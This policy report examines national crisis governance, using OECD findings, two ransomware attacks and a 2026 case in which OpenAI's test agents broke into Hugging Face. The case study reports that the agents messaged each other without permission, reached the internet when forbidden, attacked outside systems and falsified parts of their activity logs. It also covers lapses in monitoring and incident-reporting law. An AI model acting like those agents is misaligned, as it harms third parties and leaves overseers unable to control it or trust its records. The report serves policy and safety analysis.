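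Italy has an operational committee on this model. It brings the armed forces, police, fire service, Red Cross, health service, scientific agencies and infrastructure companies together in one room, under the head of civil protection. Volunteers can provide much of the extra capacity. Germany has more than 1.8 million in civil protection and relief work, according to the OECD. France and Britain set up online platforms during COVID-19 to match volunteers with tasks they could do safely.

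In a chain of command, unlike in a network, everyone knows whose order to follow, and an inquiry can later establish who gave it. The United States built its Incident Command System around a single structure, a common vocabulary and unified command, and federal, state and local governments, charities and companies can all use it for incidents of any size. Baubion presents it as a tool for conventional crises, but it meets several of the requirements for a network because many organisations can join it and it expands with the event. Baubion argues that breaking the chain of command can sometimes improve a response, yet also wants leaders with "sufficient authority" to steer everyone. The choice between a chain of command and a network is therefore partly one of degree. Governments can let local teams improvise and still settle in advance who decides when two organisations disagree.

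During COVID-19, most respondents set up temporary bodies alongside their existing crisis structures. These bodies improved communication between sectors but, the OECD reports, made the division of labour and lines of responsibility less clear. Some governments appointed a coordinator, including Italy, which gave the job to its head of civil protection in January 2020.

New Zealand's rules deal with part of the problem. Controllers classify each incident using predefined severity categories, and the rules specify who leads when several controllers are involved. Central government could use such a scale to decide when to step in, if somebody recognises early how severe a novel event is.

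### Cooperation between countries

Countries cooperate most routinely on monitoring. Weather services exchange data every day through the World Meteorological Organization, and international systems also track tsunamis, volcanic ash and disease outbreaks. Joint operations require closer cooperation. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg have linked their national crisis centres under a memorandum signed in 2006. The centres share information on crises with cross-border effects through a system that runs day and night, and stayed in constant contact during COVID-19. In September 2021 a wider group of European crisis centres set up a network for their directors-general to exchange experience.

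The EU Civil Protection Mechanism moves people and supplies as well as information. Its coordination centre helped member states exchange medical equipment during the pandemic. In 2022 other member states sent firefighters to Greece before the wildfire season began. Sending crews early works well when a hazard has a known season and some countries have crews to spare. But a pandemic can create shortages everywhere at once, leaving countries much less able to send the help they promised.

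Joint exercises can expose such problems early, but they are hard to arrange. Countries worry about different threats, have different secrets to protect and may object to playing the culprit or the victim in a scenario. Stern notes that even identifying the right counterpart in another government can be difficult, especially for a novel crisis. In 2024 the EU mechanism took part in the Magnitude exercise with teams from Germany, Austria, Greece, France and Switzerland. CoE Civ (2025), a European centre for civilian crisis management, presents a Swiss-commissioned study of how this and two other exercises can reveal institutional blind spots.

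All 27 respondents exchange knowledge about crisis management with other countries, but the OECD finds that international cooperation is among the least developed and least exercised parts of national arrangements. Governments seem to find it much easier to share experience than to practise acting together.

### Answering for decisions and learning from them

Only 12 of the 27 respondents had a body responsible for accountability in the governance of critical risks, and most of these bodies had weak powers. Six countries reported that such bodies could hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, and one reported that they could fine an agency. According to the OECD, most governments rely on elections instead. Voters can remove a minister, but they cannot easily find out which official failed to replace a stockpile. In Latvia, it took state auditors to establish that for four years the budget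 had provided none of the money requested for material reserves.

Investigations can also make people less candid. A European database of chemical accidents leaves out company names because its organisers fear that blame would stop firms from reporting honestly. Stern similarly wants legal protection for weaknesses that leaders reveal in exercises. Such protection helps people learn, but it can also shield negligence, so governments need separate procedures for learning and for investigating negligence. The Royal Commission that Australia set up after the 2019–20 bushfires could compel witnesses to testify, and it made 80 recommendations.

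Fifteen of the 27 respondents had reviewed their policies after a recent crisis other than COVID-19, compared with 26 of 36 in 2016. The decline may be smaller than it looks, since only 18 countries reported such a crisis. More worryingly, only eleven respondents published the results of their reviews, and only nine tracked whether anyone carried out the recommendations. The OECD finds that most Adherents have no standing process for learning from crises, although many have carried out one-off reviews of COVID-19.

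Governments can also draw too narrow a lesson from reviews. Before COVID-19, 20 respondents had revisited their pandemic plans after outbreaks such as MERS, Zika and Ebola, but only seven had assessed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic. Korea, by contrast, adopted 48 reforms after its MERS outbreak, including guidelines for mass testing, contact tracing and support for people in quarantine. The OECD credits these reforms with helping Korea to bring infections down quickly in March and August 2020 without closing businesses or ordering people to stay at home. However, Korea's experience with MERS was unusually relevant to COVID-19, and a country has fewer such lessons to draw on when the next crisis does not resemble the last.

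## Applying the advice to fast technological crises

Planners have few past disasters to study when a threat comes from a new technology, and the existing record can mislead them. The OECD reports that in the countries that follow the Recommendation, the average number of technological accidents fell between 1985 and 2021, while disasters from natural hazards became more frequent. A ministry that ranked risks by past events alone would put technology low on its list.

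### What the Forum says about AI

The Forum has said little about AI. Its second progress report lists AI among the subjects that governments need to understand better, along with supply chains, emerging climate risks and hybrid threats. The OECD wants governments to use that knowledge to decide where authorities should step in to prevent or limit harm. The report's overview says that technological and social change often outpaces governance, and cites AI as a technology whose risks governments must manage while also pursuing economic competitiveness and national security. Neither passage describes an AI emergency or suggests who would manage one.

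The OECD published more detailed guidance in 2024, the *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*. It defines an emerging critical risk as a critical risk that is new, or a familiar one that is changing under unfamiliar conditions. The Framework has seven steps. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* used documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials to examine how Ireland, Israel, Korea and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) carry out these steps.

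| Step | What a government does | An example from the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Looks for threats early, using horizon scanning and outside experts | Korea has a dedicated centre that analyses large data sets and convenes experts |
| 2. Assess and share | Works out what each risk might do and informs those who need to know | Israel's cabinet approves a single risk assessment that binds all ministries |
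| 3. Check readiness | Compares its resources and structures with the risk and looks for gaps | DHS manages known risks better than those without precedent |
| 4. Recommend | Decides which actions should come first | Korea ranks actions by urgency and readiness, but has no method for the whole government |
| 5. Exercise | Tests the gaps it has found and the proposed solutions | Ireland holds no regular exercises on emerging risks |
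| 6. Plan | Writes strategies that can change with the threat | Korea adds new hazards to its five-year and annual plans |
| 7. Implement | Puts the recommendations into policies and budgets | DHS has no direct process linking risk findings to its budget |

Israel did best, reaching at least the second-highest of five levels on most steps. Elsewhere, the weakest steps were mostly those that turn knowledge into action, the same gap COVID-19 exposed. Korea, for example, reminds agencies of its recommendations every six months, but the agencies don't have to respond.

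The Framework also runs on a slow cycle. Korea's expert committee meets twice a year, and Ireland produces one national assessment annually and another every three years. An AI developer can train a model, test it and lose control of it between two of these meetings or assessments.

The OECD reports that members of the Forum welcomed the Framework at their 13th meeting as a tool for reducing uncertainty and adapting to future crises. This did not commit any government to using the Framework.

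Governments had at least a general warning about AI. An OECD expert group reviewed about 250 sources, surveyed its members in 2023 and published ten priority risks in November 2024. These included unexpected harm from AI systems whose objectives do not match human preferences, and the failure of institutions to keep up with the technology. Governments can use a list like this to justify a budget and an exercise, but not to predict which company's system will fail or when.

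### Two ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The OECD lists two such attacks among the events of national significance that its members suffered between 2017 and 2023.

The first hit Colonial Pipeline, a private company that carries close to half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note on a control room computer. The company shut the pipeline within about an hour because it did not know how far the attackers had got. It called the FBI, which told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within three days the FBI publicly named the criminal group responsible. Colonial decided when to shut down, whether to pay and when to restart, while the government dealt with the fuel shortage, partly by declaring an emergency in 17 states and Washington, DC. The shortage stayed within the United States, but President Biden said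 the attackers were probably living in Russia.

The cyberattacks on Costa Rica took place in 2022, not in 2021 as the OECD states. They began in mid-April at the finance ministry, which at first told the public that its tax and customs systems had technical problems. The attacks spread to 27 public bodies. Carlos Alvarado, the outgoing president, refused to pay a ransom. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office and three weeks after the first attack. At the end of May a second wave hit the Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals. The OECD puts the losses at about $125 million. The attackers operated from abroad, the customs failure held up trade, and Costa Rica received help from Spain and the United States.

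Both governments knew the type of threat well. The scale was new in Costa Rica, where the attacks disabled much of the state at once during a change of president. General crisis powers were useful in both countries. The attacks were fairly easy to notice and understand because extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone. The Forum's advice predates the incident, and the comparison below is this report's own, not an OECD finding. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,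 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage | OpenAI's security staff, who do not grasp the importance of the messages |
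| 8 July | OpenAI has resumed its tests, and agents begin exchanging messages again | Apparently no person |
| 11–12 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack | Hugging Face, which detects it at some point before 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
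| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public, in much more detail |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but omits the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the activity only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with this, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July.

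The earliest failure was an ordinary lapse in communication. Somebody at OpenAI saw a weak signal in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not learn of its significance. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. As part of what the Forum would call an early warning system, OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

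Hugging Face had to make sense of the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Baubion wanted governments to arrange equipment and experts before a crisis, and those preparations should now include AI models that defenders can use in an emergency.

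No public body was well placed to act during the attack. The police had a victim's report but no suspect. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents, but its deputy director for homeland security told a state hearing on 10 August that this one "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's attorney general investigated later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and OpenAI did not know it needed to.

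The incident also crossed boundaries between organisations. The agents used accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI had to trace and warn their owners. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### What starts the reporting clock

Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will give developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI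 Safety Law*.

If both reporting rules had applied in July and their deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, New York's would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed its role before either date. If the deadlines had run from the end of May, when staff first saw agents breaking the rules, even California's would have passed by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. The choice of starting event therefore matters more than whether the limit is three days or fifteen. Neither limit could have helped anyone respond during the attack, which lasted about two days. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, US regulators at first gave pipeline operators 12 hours to report, and even that limit would have let much of the first day pass before a report was due.

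The definition of an incident matters even more. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, using four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion meets every condition. If it does not, New York's shorter deadline would make no difference.

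When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden their actions. METR later found that agents had falsified small parts of their activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This evidence of deception became public 16 days after the state hearing. It does not settle whether the law applied, but it supports Arnold and Llerena's objection that a developer should not have to establish all the facts before filing a report meant to reveal them.

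Officials have a reason to keep the threshold high, because an agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the serious one. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena argue that a short report takes little effort, so lawmakers can require it for a wide range of events and save detailed reports for the worst. California already requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

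In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an event and its effects. Countries that adopt it could compare incidents and spot patterns. But it does not require anyone to report, so the facts about Hugging Face would not have come out any sooner with it.

### Who holds the facts and who can check them

The Forum's advice assumes that governments can obtain information from companies through networks, agreements and trust built before the crisis. Fukushima had already shown that a private operator could leave a government poorly informed. Governments depend on companies even more with AI. A nuclear regulator at least knows what a reactor is and where it is, but the model mainly responsible for this intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI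 policy think tank IAPS, notes that what policymakers learn about the case depends on voluntary disclosure.

Public bodies did ask questions. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California issued subpoenas and then sued the company on 16 November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public material and redacted messages, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.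 OpenAI responds that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI has reason to complain, because a company that discloses an incident attracts lawsuits and hearings that a quieter competitor may escape. Stern described the same incentive among firms asked to join crisis exercises. A legal duty to report would at least apply to every developer.

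METR's investigation is the best independent evidence, but OpenAI set its terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to the agents' behaviour. The investigation therefore did not cover the signs in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR took no payment, and OpenAI extended the original two-day visit and supplied more data when the researchers found gaps.

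A crisis manager most needs to know why a warning in May did not lead to action. Because of these limits, the public has little beyond OpenAI's own account to explain this, although METR can describe what the agents did.

The investigation also shows how few people can do this work. The three researchers had to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they made some drafting and editing choices partly to avoid discouraging future invitations. This dependence is a good argument for public investigators who do not need an invitation.

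The Forum recommends listing experts in advance. In an AI emergency, though, many of the people who best understand a model work for the company that built it or for a competitor. A list would therefore help only if governments also paid independent specialists to practise between crises and gave them a legal right to see the evidence. Arnold and Llerena similarly call for investigative powers, more expert staff and more use of outside auditors, and suggest that the United States draw on Britain's AI Security Institute.

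### General capacities and special ones

There is a good case for relying on general crisis capacities. An AI system that disabled a power grid would leave people without heat, water and hospital care, and emergency services would respond much as they would after a storm. Governments eased the Colonial fuel shortage without understanding the malware. Most of what Hugging Face did was also standard practice, such as closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the damaged systems, replacing passwords and calling in outside specialists. Failures to pass on a warning, like OpenAI's, are common in hospital scandals and industrial accidents. A separate AI emergency body might also fragment authority further. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* finds that fragmented authority already hinders coordination, and that Ireland has no standard procedure for emerging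 risks that cut across departments.

The opposing case depends on what happens before the damage becomes visible. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents can begin and end over a weekend, leaving too little time to assemble a crisis cell. Investigators may need AI to read the evidence. The victim may not know whose system is responsible, and the system's owner may not know that it is out of control. Physical disasters rarely combine all of these problems. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) quotes former officials and security experts who warn that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could expose US government networks to similar accidents.

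General capacities should deal with most of the consequences of an AI incident, and duplicating them would be wasteful. Governments need special arrangements for a different stage of the crisis, when they must detect the incident, identify the developer, obtain the records and get the system stopped. These arrangements would cost much less than a new emergency service. They include a duty to report loss of control even if no one has been hurt yet, a contact at each developer who can halt a test at any hour, and an official with clear authority to call that contact.

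Governments could test such arrangements fairly cheaply through exercises. Korea has already added electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters to its national exercises. An AI exercise could start with the situation Hugging Face faced on 16 July, an intrusion by agents whose owner nobody knew. Ministers would have to decide whom to call, who may demand the records and who may order a company to stop its tests.
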